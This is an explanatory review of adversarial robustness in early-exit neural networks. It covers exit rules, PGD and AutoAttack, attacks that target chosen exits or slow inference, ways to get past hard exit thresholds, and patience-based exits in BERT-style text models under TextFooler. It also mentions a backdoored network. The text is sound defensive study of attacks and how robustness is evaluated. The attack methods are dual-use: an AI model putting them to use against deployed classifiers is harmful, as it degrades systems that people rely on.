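# Adversarial robustness of early-exit neural networks, and whether dynamic inference makes robust models cheaper

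## What is an early-exit network, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

An early-exit network is a neural network that has classifiers at several depths and can stop at any of them. An ordinary image classifier runs all of its layers on every image. An early-exit network runs a small classifier after the first few layers, and if the result passes a test, the network returns it as the prediction and skips the remaining layers. Engineers use this design to save time and energy, especially on phones and other small devices. It is a form of dynamic inference, in which the amount of computation depends on the input.

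Adversarial perturbations are changes to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a classifier return the wrong label. Networks that withstand them tend to be large and need a lot of computation, so stopping early would be more useful for them than for ordinary networks. However, the shortened computation may not itself be robust. Researchers have tested this mostly in image classification, often on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32×32-pixel photographs with ten and a hundred classes respectively.

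### Adding exits to a backbone

The starting point is a backbone, an ordinary network with a single output. It is a chain of blocks, each working on the output of the one before:

$$f(x) = f_b(\dots f_2(f_1(x)))$$

An exit after block $i$ adds a small classifier $c_i$, which takes the features from the first $i$ blocks and returns a probability for each class. The backbone's own output becomes the final exit. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (Montello, Güldenring and colleagues, 2025) credits Panda and colleagues with the first version, in 2016, which added linear classifiers to the layers of an already trained network.

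BranchyNet, from Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, trains everything together. Each exit has its own loss, a number that grows as the exit puts less probability on the correct class, and training minimises the weighted sum

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n L_n$$

over the $N$ exits. The weights $w_n$ matter a little. In a two-exit version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, a weight of 1.0 on the first exit and 0.3 on the last gave about 1% higher accuracy than equal weights. The explanation in the paper is that a heavier early loss regularises the later layers.

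On some backbones, though, adding an early exit makes the final exit less accurate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, added one intermediate classifier to a ResNet, a standard deep image network, and the final exit's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by up to 7%. They suspect that the early classifier pushes the first layers to produce features it can use immediately, which destroys information the later layers need. The early classifier is also weak, because the first layers extract only fine detail, and classifying an image requires coarse features that cover the whole image. Their own architecture, MSDNet, addresses both problems. It computes coarse and fine features side by side from the first layer on, and it connects each layer to all later ones, so that later layers can bypass features degraded by an early exit.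 On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, MSDNet reached about 75% accuracy with an average of 1.7 billion arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per image, about six points more than a ResNet with the same computational budget.

A third design needs no new architecture. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) added six exits to each of four standard networks, at the layers closest to 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% of the network's full computation. They trained the exits in two ways. The first freezes the backbone and trains only the new classifiers, which is quick and leaves the original predictions unchanged. The second trains the backbone and exits jointly from scratch, with each exit's loss weight rising from 0.01 to that exit's share of the full computation. Joint training gave better exits. For a Wide ResNet that scored 60.3% on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes),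 the best of the six added exits reached 54.6% with a frozen backbone and 62.2% with joint training. The choice also matters for robustness, because a frozen backbone keeps whatever resistance to attack it had, while joint training changes the layers that every exit depends on.

### The exit rule

A trained network with several exits still needs a test that says where to stop. BranchyNet's test uses entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes:

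$$H(y) = \sum_{c} y_c \log \frac{1}{y_c}$$

With three classes, an output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of about 0.11, and an output of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) has an entropy of about 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. If the threshold is 0.3, the first input stops at this exit and the second goes on to the next. The final exit has no threshold and always returns a label.

MSDNet and Shallow-Deep Networks use a simpler quantity, the confidence, which is the largest class probability at an exit. An input stops at the first exit where the confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) point out in *Beyond Greedy Exits* that early exits can be highly confident in a wrong class. They also note that developers choose $\tau$ on a fixed validation set, which works only as long as later inputs resemble that set. Their concern is ordinary data drift, but an attacker can produce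 unfamiliar inputs on purpose.

### What a prediction costs

Let $C_k$ be the cost of running the network from the input up to exit $k$, everything on the way included, and $q_k$ the share of inputs that stop there. The expected cost per input is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = \sum_k q_k C_k$$

Suppose a network has three exits, and reaching them takes 30%, 60% and 100% of its full computation. These percentages are round numbers for illustration, but Teerapittayanon and colleagues measured the shares in the table on CIFAR-10, using their three-exit versions of AlexNet and a 110-layer ResNet.

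| Exit | Cost up to the exit | Share stopping (AlexNet) | Share × cost | Share stopping (ResNet) | Share × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 65.6% | 0.20 | 41.5% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 25.2% | 0.15 | 13.8% | 0.08 |
| Final | 1.00 | 9.2% | 0.09 | 44.7% | 0.45 |
| Average cost | | | 0.44 | | 0.65 |

The saving in computation depends on the inputs as much as on the network. With identical exits, one set of shares saves 56% and the other saves 35%.

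The three-exit AlexNet ran 1.5 times as fast as its backbone on a CPU and 2.4 times as fast on a GPU, with slightly higher accuracy (79.2% against 78.4%). The ResNet ran 1.9 times as fast on both and lost a point and a half of accuracy. These timings are for one image at a time. A batch isn't finished until its slowest image is, so early exits reduce running time by less than they reduce FLOPs.

Changing the thresholds changes the share of inputs that stop at each exit. In *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran a six-exit MSDNet on CIFAR-10 under three settings of the exit rule. With the loosest setting, inputs stopped at exit 2.1 on average and the network ran 2.9 times as fast as at full depth. With the strictest, the average was exit 4.8 and the speedup was 1.3 times. Comparisons across papers are much less reliable than comparisons within one. Montello and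 colleagues found so little agreement on datasets, backbones and measurements that they left numerical results out of their survey of early exits.

### Who chooses the exit

Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways of using such a network. In one, anytime prediction, an outside event ends the computation, and the network returns the output of the last exit it has reached. Their example is an app that uses one network to process video at a fixed frame rate on thousands of different Android phones. A fast phone computes more layers per frame than a slow one. The content of the picture does not affect which exit is used.

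In budgeted batch classification, the operator has a fixed amount of computation for a whole set of images and can spend it unevenly. The exit rule determines how much each image gets. Huang and colleagues assume that an input has the same probability $q$ of stopping at each exit it reaches, and solve for the $q$ at which the expected computation meets the budget. They then set the thresholds so that about the right share of validation images stops at each exit. With the three computation figures above and $q = 0.5$, the shares are 57, 29 and 14%, and the average computation is 0.49. That average holds for new images if they resemble the validation images, but nothing enforces it.

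Under anytime prediction, an attacker's perturbation can change only the label, but when a threshold determines the exit, the perturbation can also change which exit gives the label and therefore how much computation the network uses.

### Adversarial perturbations

An attack needs a stated limit on how much it can change an image, since anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the picture. This literature usually uses an L-infinity limit, which caps the change to each pixel value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image, but each by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack with a particular limit, so the figure means little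 unless both are stated.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the limit and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attack moves every value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that goes past the limit. PGD-20 repeats this step 20 times.

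Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the limit $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for network weights $\theta$ that keep even that worst loss small. Adversarial training approximates the solution by running PGD on each batch of training images and then updating the weights on the perturbed versions. With seven PGD steps in training and a limit of 8/255, their best CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training.

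### Why a high score can be false

PGD searches for adversarial examples by following the gradient of the loss, so it fails when that gradient is uninformative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes gradient masking as the case where a defence "does not have useful gradients" for building adversarial examples. The examples still exist, and an attacker can find them with a different search. Masking can happen by accident, as Croce and Hein show in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). When a classifier gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss is almost zero. Rounding can then make it exactly zero, which leaves PGD at its starting point. Croce and Hein divided the raw outputs of one such published CIFAR-10 defence by a constant. This changed none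 of its predictions, but PGD, which had barely worked before, gave a far more accurate estimate of its robustness.

Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that use different losses and halve their step size when progress stalls. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model's outputs and uses no gradients, so masked gradients cannot stop it. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten points lower. They propose AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. Masking is still a problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) traces the good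 scores of a more recent defence to masking that two existing tests would have exposed.

Early-exit networks deserve particular suspicion on this point because the threshold that decides whether to exit is a step function. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based attacks can't follow it. The four attacks in AutoAttack are also designed for networks with one output, so anyone applying them to an early-exit network has to choose which output or outputs to attack.

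### Why robust models are expensive

A robust network has to separate the boxes of allowed perturbations around images, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves. Mądry and colleagues tested how network size affects robustness by repeatedly doubling a small network on handwritten digits and by widening a ResNet tenfold on CIFAR-10. The loss under attack fell as the networks grew. At the small end, adversarial training with PGD produced a network that predicted one fixed class for every input, although ordinary training of the same network worked.

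Later records fit the pattern. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a very large Wide ResNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models, and the best is the same size and reaches 75.28%. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, about six points below that of the best ordinary model. With the usual ten-step attack, each training step also takes nine times the computation of an ordinary one.

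However, Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a 79-million-parameter network that beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters, by about a point, with the same training budget and less than a third of the computation per prediction. They had matched the amount of training data to the model size more carefully. Better training can therefore replace some of the capacity that robust models appear to need, so an early-exit network that reduces the computation of a robust backbone has to be compared with a smaller, well-trained model.

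### What has to survive an attack

For an early-exit network, robustness concerns both the label and the running time. The label comes from whichever exit the input stops at. The shares $q_k$ in the running-time formula come from clean images, and a perturbation that makes the early exits less confident sends inputs deeper (a slowdown attack). In the AlexNet example above, an attacker who pushed every image to the final exit would raise the average running time from 0.44 to 1.00 without changing any label.

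Early exits could make the predicted label either less or more robust. An exit that uses 15% of the full network's computation is a small network, and adversarial training helped small networks least, although this exit shares its layers with a larger network and trains alongside it. But Kaya and colleagues found that extra depth sometimes hurts. In up to about half of a network's errors on ordinary images, an earlier exit had the right answer and the later layers lost it, an effect they call overthinking. Early exits also raised a backdoored network's accuracy on images carrying the trigger from 12% to 84%. However, a backdoor attack corrupts the training data, so this result is little evidence of robustness to perturbations computed against the exits themselves. The question is whether an early exit can be as robust as the full network when the attacker knows about both.

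## How does an attacker fool a network with several outputs?

PGD searches for a perturbation that increases a loss, and an early-exit network has a separate loss at every exit, so an attacker must first decide which of them to increase. Most studies assume a white-box attacker, who knows the weights, the thresholds and the gradient at each exit. A threshold rule involves no randomness, so this attacker can also run the network on a perturbed image and see where it stops and what label it returns.

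### Four attack forms

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Triple Wins*, defined three attacks for networks with several outputs. Each is a choice of what to maximise, and the search itself can be PGD or any other algorithm. Let $f_i(x)$ be the class probabilities at exit $i$ of $N$, $y$ the correct label, and $L$ the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to $y$. The single attack raises the loss of one exit:

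$$x_i^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_i(x'), y)$$

This takes one run of PGD, and the attacker only has to compute the layers up to exit $i$. The perturbation may do little if the image stops somewhere else. The average attack takes every exit into account:

$$x_{avg}^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L(f_j(x'), y)$$

It also takes one run, because a single backward pass through the network collects the gradients of all the exits. However, only one exit will give the label, and the attacker spends part of a limited perturbation on the others. The max-average attack is a compromise. The attacker computes all $N$ single attacks and keeps the one that raises the mean loss most:

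$$x_{max}^{adv} = x_{i^*}^{adv}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L(f_j(x_i^{adv}), y)$$

The max-average attack requires one full attack per exit. *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a four-exit ResNet-18, max-average with PGD-20 took 13.5 milliseconds per image, while an attack that needs only one run took 3.9. With AutoAttack, the times were about 2.0 and 0.55 seconds.

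The extra computation doesn't always make the attack stronger. The average attack searches every allowed perturbation, so with a perfect search it would always reach a mean loss at least as high as max-average, which selects from only $N$ candidates. But PGD is an imperfect search, and a high mean loss doesn't guarantee a wrong label. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) found that a VGG-16 (a standard image network) with ordinary training had 10% accuracy under the average attack and 27% under max-average. Hu and colleagues found the opposite order on a seven-exit ResNet they had trained against the average attack, with 42.1% accuracy under the average attack and 40.5% under max-average.

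Xu and colleagues added the partial attack, in which the attacker picks any non-empty set $E$ of exits:

$$x_{E}^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} L(f_i(x'), y)$$

A partial attack is the single attack when $E$ contains one exit and the average attack when it contains all of them. Each partial attack takes no more computation than an average attack, but a network with $N$ exits has $2^N - 1$ possible sets. Four exits give 15 sets, seven give 127, and the 27 exits of one network in Hong and colleagues' experiments give about 134 million. The choice of set matters because attacking exits that the network does not use (exit mismatch) makes it look more robust than it is.

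| Attack | What the attacker raises | PGD runs per image | PGD-20 steps with seven exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Loss of one exit | 1 | 20 |
| Average | Mean loss of all exits | 1 | 20 |
| Max-average | Loss of each exit in turn, keeping the result with the highest mean loss | $N$ | 140 |
| Partial | Mean loss of a chosen set | 1 per set | 20 for one set, 2,540 for all 127 |

Hu and colleagues tested each network with a single attack on each exit, the average attack and the max-average attack, and took the lowest accuracy as the network's robustness. For the seven-exit ResNet, this meant nine attacks. This method is stricter than using one attack, but still lenient, because different attacks can succeed on different images. The share of images that the ResNet classifies correctly under all nine attacks can therefore be lower than the lowest of the nine accuracies.

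### When an attack succeeds

None of these formulas contains the exit rule. In anytime prediction that is a small problem, because the attacker needs only a wrong label at the exit where the computation ends. With thresholds, the label comes from the first exit that is confident enough. Let $\hat{y}_k$ be the label at exit $k$, $s_k$ its confidence and $\tau_k$ its threshold. It follows from the formal statement of the rule in the supplement by Xu and colleagues that a perturbed image $x'$ fools the network exactly when some exit $k$ satisfies

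$$\hat{y}_k(x') \ne y, \qquad s_k(x') \ge \tau_k, \qquad s_j(x') < \tau_j \ \text{ for every } j < k$$

The final exit has no threshold, so the middle condition does not apply when $k = N$. For an entropy rule, the comparisons reverse because low entropy means high confidence.

Kaya and colleagues use a slightly different fallback. If no exit, including the final one, reaches the threshold, their network returns the most confident prediction from any exit. An attacker who keeps every exit below the threshold must also make a wrong prediction the most confident one, so fooling the final exit may not be enough.

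An attacker can target any exit, so the network is robust on an image only if no perturbation within the limit succeeds at any of them. Some exits are harder to attack than others. To succeed at exit 1, the perturbation only has to produce a confident wrong label there. To succeed at a later exit, the same perturbation must also keep confidence low at every earlier exit.

### A two-exit example

In this example, a network with two exits classifies a photograph of a cat as cat, dog or frog. The threshold at exit 1 is 0.9, as in the main experiments of *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026), a paper on an attack that manipulates the choice of exit to leak private inputs. The probabilities in the example are invented.

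| Image | Exit 1 (cat, dog, frog) | Exit 2 (cat, dog, frog) | Stops at | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | Exit 2 | Cat |
| Perturbed | 0.05, 0.93, 0.02 | 0.85, 0.13, 0.02 if it ran | Exit 1 | Dog |

On the clean image, exit 1 has a confidence of only 0.50, so the network continues to exit 2, which gives the right answer. Suppose exit 2 is robust on this image, meaning that no perturbation within the limit changes its label. The attacker can still perturb the image so that exit 1 is confident it shows a dog. The network then stops at exit 1 and never runs exit 2. The perturbed image also takes less computation than the clean one, so an operator who watches for unusually slow inputs won't notice the attack.

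Early exits can also make a network more robust. If exit 1 stays correct and its confidence stays above the threshold under every allowed perturbation of an input, that input never reaches exit 2, so exit 2's fragility doesn't matter. Testing only the final exit therefore doesn't show how robust the whole network is.

An attacker can easily cause confident mistakes at the early exits of a network with ordinary training. Hong and colleagues measured how early a network's inputs exit on a scale from 0, where all of them reach the final exit, to nearly 1, where most stop very early. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to about 8/255, the average attack raised this measure from 0.77 to 0.85 for their VGG-16 and cut accuracy from 89% to 10%. For a 56-layer ResNet, the measure rose from 0.52 to 0.82 and accuracy fell from 87% to 1%. The attack made the networks confident at early exits even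 though its objective has no term for confidence. After adversarial training against the average attack, the attack no longer raised the measure on the VGG-16, where it was 0.53 on clean images and 0.47 under attack.

*Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need* (Haque and Yang, 2023) introduces the Early Attack, which tries to make every early exit wrong while the final exit keeps its original label. One term in its loss preserves the gap between the original label and the other classes at the final exit, and another lowers the original label's probability at the early exits. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 81% of inputs for a ResNet, 35% for a VGG and 11% for a MobileNet (a small network designed for phones). On CIFAR-100, it succeeded on 86% to 97%. Ordinary PGD almost never fooled every early exit while preserving the final label, because it has no term that protects that label.

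These rates show that early exits can mislabel an input that the final exit labels correctly, but they are not error rates for a network with confidence thresholds. Haque and Yang did not require the early exits to be confident, so some of these inputs might continue past all of them and get the right label at the final exit. Their attack also trades off the size of the perturbation against the loss instead of setting a fixed limit on the size, which makes the results hard to compare with robust accuracy at 8/255.

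An attacker who maximises the mean loss across exits can choose a perturbation that fails. Suppose that one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.92 at exit 1 and 0.0001 at exit 2. The two losses are 0.08 and 9.21, with a mean of 4.65. Another perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.05 at exit 1, with nearly all the rest on one wrong class, and 0.85 at exit 2. Its mean loss is only 1.58. The attacker therefore picks the first perturbation, and the network stops at exit 1 with the right label, although the second would have made it stop there with the wrong one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call such a loss inconsistent because even a perfect search for its maximum can return an attack that fails. They found this fault in many published tests of defences.

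### Getting past the hard threshold

The obvious remedy is to attack the complete network, exit rule included. Let $g_1$ be 1 if exit 1 reaches its threshold and 0 if it does not. The loss of the two-exit network is

$$L_{net} = g_1 L_1 + (1 - g_1) L_2$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla L_{net} = g_1 \nabla L_1 + (1 - g_1)\nabla L_2 + (L_1 - L_2)\nabla g_1$$

The attacker needs the last term to find out how to change the exit, but this term is zero almost everywhere because $g_1$ is a step function. The clean cat image stops at exit 2, so $g_1 = 0$ and only $\nabla L_2$ is left. Because of this gradient masking, PGD attacks only the robust exit and fails unless it crosses the threshold at exit 1 by accident.

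One substitute for the step is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde{g}_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - \tau_1)/T}}$$

A small $T$ makes the curve resemble the step, but it also brings back the problem of a near-zero slope away from the threshold. At a confidence of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.9, the slope is about 0.18 with $T = 0.1$ and about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ with $T = 0.01$. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compares attacks that use several such curves, including sigmoid, arctangent and piecewise-linear curves. It covers spiking neural networks, whose units fire only above a hard threshold, so it is an analogy rather than evidence about exits.

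*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running the real network, with its hard step, on the forward pass and replacing the step with its smooth approximation only on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often takes more steps. But using the approximation on both passes was many times less effective in the paper's experiments, or did not work at all.

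An attacker can also directly optimise the number that the network compares with the threshold. *GradMDM* (Pan, Foo and colleagues, 2023) does this for networks that skip layers, where an optional layer runs if its gate value $G_i$ is above $\tau$. To switch on as many layers as possible, the attacker maximises $\sum_i \min(G_i, \tau)$, which does not increase when a gate value rises past the threshold. With 32 gates, pushing some past the threshold often pulled others back below it. The same conflict is likely in an early-exit network, because the exits share layers and an attack on a late exit has to make that exit confident and the earlier ones unsure.

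For keeping an exit unsure, Hong and colleagues push its output towards equal probabilities for all classes, which gives the lowest possible confidence and the highest entropy. They used this for slowdown attacks, but it also supplies the missing part of an attack on the label. To make exit $k$ return a wrong class $t$, an attacker can minimise

$$-\log f_{k,t}(x') + \lambda \sum_{j<k} \mathrm{CE}(u, f_j(x'))$$

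where $f_{k,t}$ is the probability of class $t$ at exit $k$, $u$ gives every class the same probability, CE is the cross-entropy between $u$ and the output of exit $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. For exit 1 the sum is empty, and this is an ordinary attack towards a chosen class. Trying every exit takes $N$ runs for each wrong class, so with one wrong class it costs about as much as max-average, and it follows the success condition much more closely.

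Xu and colleagues count how often the network uses each exit under an average attack, then model its choice of exit as random, with those frequencies as the probabilities. They list this assumption as a limitation, since a threshold rule is not random and the attacker can influence it.

### An ensemble or a larger target

Hu and colleagues expected extra exits to make a network more robust. They regard an early-exit network as a compact ensemble of classifiers that share most of their weights, and earlier work had found that ensembles could improve robustness. A perturbation computed for one exit may fail if the image stops at another. For text classification, *BERT Loses Patience* (2020) similarly argues that an attacker has to fool several classifiers at once, and that these may rely on different features.

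That argument depends on the exit rule. The method in *BERT Loses Patience* stops only when several exits in a row agree on the label. The paper describes the rule of Kaya and colleagues as vulnerable because a single classifier makes the final prediction. Under a threshold rule, an attacker needs only one exit to be confidently wrong, as long as the earlier exits are too unsure to stop. Requiring agreement would make the network more like a real ensemble, but the network would have to run more exits before it could stop.

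Ensembles have not been a reliable defence either. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, including ensembles. Defences with many components often failed once they targeted one or two of those components.

Haque and Yang took the less hopeful view that exits add places to attack. Shared layers could make this worse, because a perturbation that corrupts the second block's output features affects every later exit. *NEO-KD*, a method for training early-exit networks, is designed to address this problem, in which an adversarial example aimed at one exit also lowers the accuracy of all the others. Haque and Yang found that attacks on the final exit also changed the first exit's label in more than 77% of their examples.

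How well an attack on one exit transfers to another has to be measured. Haque and Yang attribute Early Attack's high success on the ResNet to its widely spaced exits, which depend less on one another. MobileNet's last two exits are only two layers apart, and the attack usually failed to fool one without fooling the other. Low transfer would not make a network safe, because a robust exit 2 gives no protection if exit 1 is weak and the network accepts exit 1's confident predictions, however different the features the two exits use.

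## Do early exits protect a network that was trained in the ordinary way?

An early-exit network trained in the ordinary way keeps very little robust accuracy when an attack targets the exits themselves. Several studies report that adding exits makes such a network harder to fool without the extra computation of adversarial training, perhaps because a perturbation aimed at one exit often fails at another. In most of these studies, though, the attacker either knew nothing about the exits or targeted a different output from the one that gave the label.

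### Overthinking

The hope that early exits might protect a network came from research on mistakes with ordinary, unattacked inputs. Kaya and colleagues had attributed up to half of these mistakes to overthinking, in which an early exit gives the right answer but the later layers change it to a wrong one.

On Tiny ImageNet, the final exit of their VGG-16 with a frozen backbone classified 59% of the images correctly, but at least one of the network's seven classifiers was right for 75%. Some of the difference is luck, since seven classifiers have more chances to be right than one. But there were 46 images that only the first exit classified correctly. In one of them, the first exit recognised the overall shape of a banana, while the final exit responded to its exposed top and returned "ice cream".

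An adversarial perturbation might work in a similar way, by changing fine details that cause errors only in the later layers. The backdoor experiment fits this idea. The trigger was a small white square that made the network label any image as a dog. On images with the trigger, the fourth exit was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final exit 12%. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, most images exited before the layers where the trigger caused most of the errors. However, Kaya and colleagues added the exits after the backdoor was in place, so the attack had not been optimised against them.

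Even without an attacker, a confidence threshold recovers only part of the accuracy lost to overthinking, where an early exit classifies an image correctly but the final exit does not. In these cases, the early exit's average confidence was about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct predictions. Most of these images therefore continue past the exit that classified them correctly.

### Early-exit networks against their backbones

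Haque and Yang directly compared static networks with dynamic ones. They also describe networks that skip layers, but they tested only early exits. The static networks were a VGG-16, a 56-layer ResNet and a MobileNet, and the dynamic networks were early-exit versions of the same three.

They studied a black-box attacker, who can't see the target's weights. This attacker sends images to the target, records the labels, trains a substitute network on them, and attacks the substitute in the hope that the perturbations transfer. Haque and Yang used half of the held-out validation images for this, along with copies that had added noise or altered brightness. In one direction, the substitute was static and the target had early exits:

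| Static substitute | Early-exit target |
|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | VGG-16 |
| MobileNet | MobileNet |
| MobileNet | ResNet-56 |

In the other direction, the roles were reversed. The attacks were PGD and FGSM, a faster method that takes a single gradient step.

On average, perturbations transferred better from early-exit networks to static ones than the other way round. The paper shows the success rates only in charts. The same pattern appeared with a third attack and on Tiny ImageNet. Haque and Yang conclude that early-exit networks are more robust.

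That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because reversing the roles changes the source of the attack as well as its target. Haque and Yang also found that early-exit networks make better substitutes, which could explain the whole difference even if both kinds of target were equally vulnerable. In two of the three pairs, the architecture changes too. A cleaner test would use the same substitute to attack a backbone and its early-exit version.

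The results for individual exits also depend on what the attacker knows. For the VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, more than 45% of black-box perturbations failed to change the label at the first exit. On CIFAR-100, fewer than 30% failed for each of the three networks. White-box attacks on the final output usually changed the first exit's label too. Haque and Yang recommend placing the first exit very early, because the VGG-16's first exit comes after only two layers and resisted black-box attacks best. But the three networks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about placement.

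The most useful comparison would be between the robust accuracy of a backbone and that of its early-exit version under white-box attacks with the same perturbation limit, but Haque and Yang did not make it. Two years earlier, the survey *Dynamic Neural Networks* (2021) had called the robustness of dynamic networks "interesting yet understudied".

### Waiting for exits to agree

The clearest gain over an unmodified backbone comes from text classification. *BERT Loses Patience* tests its agreement rule on ALBERT, a compact language model, with a classifier after each of the 12 layers. The main experiments use a patience of 6, which means the model stops once seven classifiers in a row agree. With this setting, the model ran 1.57 times as fast as the original and was slightly more accurate.

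The attack was TextFooler, which replaces important words with near-synonyms until the label changes. It is black-box, meaning it only queries the model. SNLI and MNLI test whether one sentence follows from another, and Yelp is a collection of reviews. The table gives the percentage of texts that each model still classified correctly after the attack.

| Dataset | ALBERT | With confidence exits | With patience exits |
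|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.5 | 9.2 | 19.3 |
| MNLI, matched | 9.8 | 15.4 | 30.2 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 7.9 | 13.8 | 25.6 |
| Yelp | 7.3 | 11.4 | 18.1 |

Accuracy after the attack was two to four times as high with patience exits as without exits, and confidence exits gave a smaller gain. TextFooler queries the complete model, including its exit rule, so exit mismatch doesn't affect the results. But the attack still succeeded on most texts, and it needed only 7 to 29% more queries against the patience model than against the original. The paper has no white-box test, although Haque and Yang cite it as evidence of better white-box robustness.

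The paper's theory of why patience helps also depends on there being no attacker. It gives a condition under which the rule improves ordinary accuracy on a two-class problem, but the proof multiplies the error rates of successive classifiers, as if their mistakes were independent. If each of five classifiers is wrong on 20% of texts, all five are wrong on only $0.2^5$, or 0.03%, of texts when their mistakes are independent, but on 20% when their mistakes always coincide. An attacker looks for inputs on which the mistakes coincide, and such inputs are easier to find when the classifiers share layers.

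Patience also leaves the running time open to attack, the subject of *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023).

### Noise and blur

Robustness can also mean coping with poor-quality images that nobody has tampered with. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions* (Mehra, Seto and colleagues, 2022) tested a VGG-16 and a ResNet-56, each with six added exits, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at several strengths.

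If every corrupted image stopped at the first exit that classified it correctly, accuracy would be at least 10 points higher than at the final exit, with about 40% less computation. But choosing that exit requires the correct label, which a real network doesn't have. Practical rules based on confidence, patience or similarity to training images raised accuracy by about 1 point.

To explain the gap to the ideal rule, Mehra and colleagues consider images that at least one exit classifies correctly. Let $k^*$ be the first correct exit and $k$ the exit that the rule chooses. The network underthinks if $k < k^*$, which always gives a wrong label. It overthinks if $k > k^*$ and exit $k$ is wrong. This mistake can occur at any exit after $k^*$, whereas Kaya and colleagues' figures count only mistakes at the final exit. Both errors became more common on corrupted images. Stricter thresholds reduced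 underthinking but increased overthinking, so the gap stayed about the same.

They trace much of the problem to calibration, or how well an exit's confidence matches its accuracy. Corruption made the exits overconfident, so images left the network too early. Training with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each image, improved calibration and narrowed the gap.

These results say little about adversarial attacks, because a corruption does not depend on the network. Let $\hat{y}$ be the label the network returns, and let $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ be 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy under corruption is an average over corruptions $c$ from a fixed list:

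$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(c(x)) = y\}\right]$$

Robust accuracy uses the worst perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(x+\delta) = y\}\right]$$

A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values. Moving each one up or down by the full limit already gives $2^{3072}$ possible perturbations. If one in a billion of these fools the network, random noise will almost never produce one, but an attacker who follows the gradient may find one within a few steps. A network can therefore classify noisy images well and still have no robust accuracy. Corruptions can be harder than adversarial perturbations in one respect, because heavy blur may change pixels by far more than 8/255.

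Still, if ordinary blur can make an early exit confident in a wrong label, a perturbation optimised for that purpose should do so more easily.

### Intermediate layers under attack

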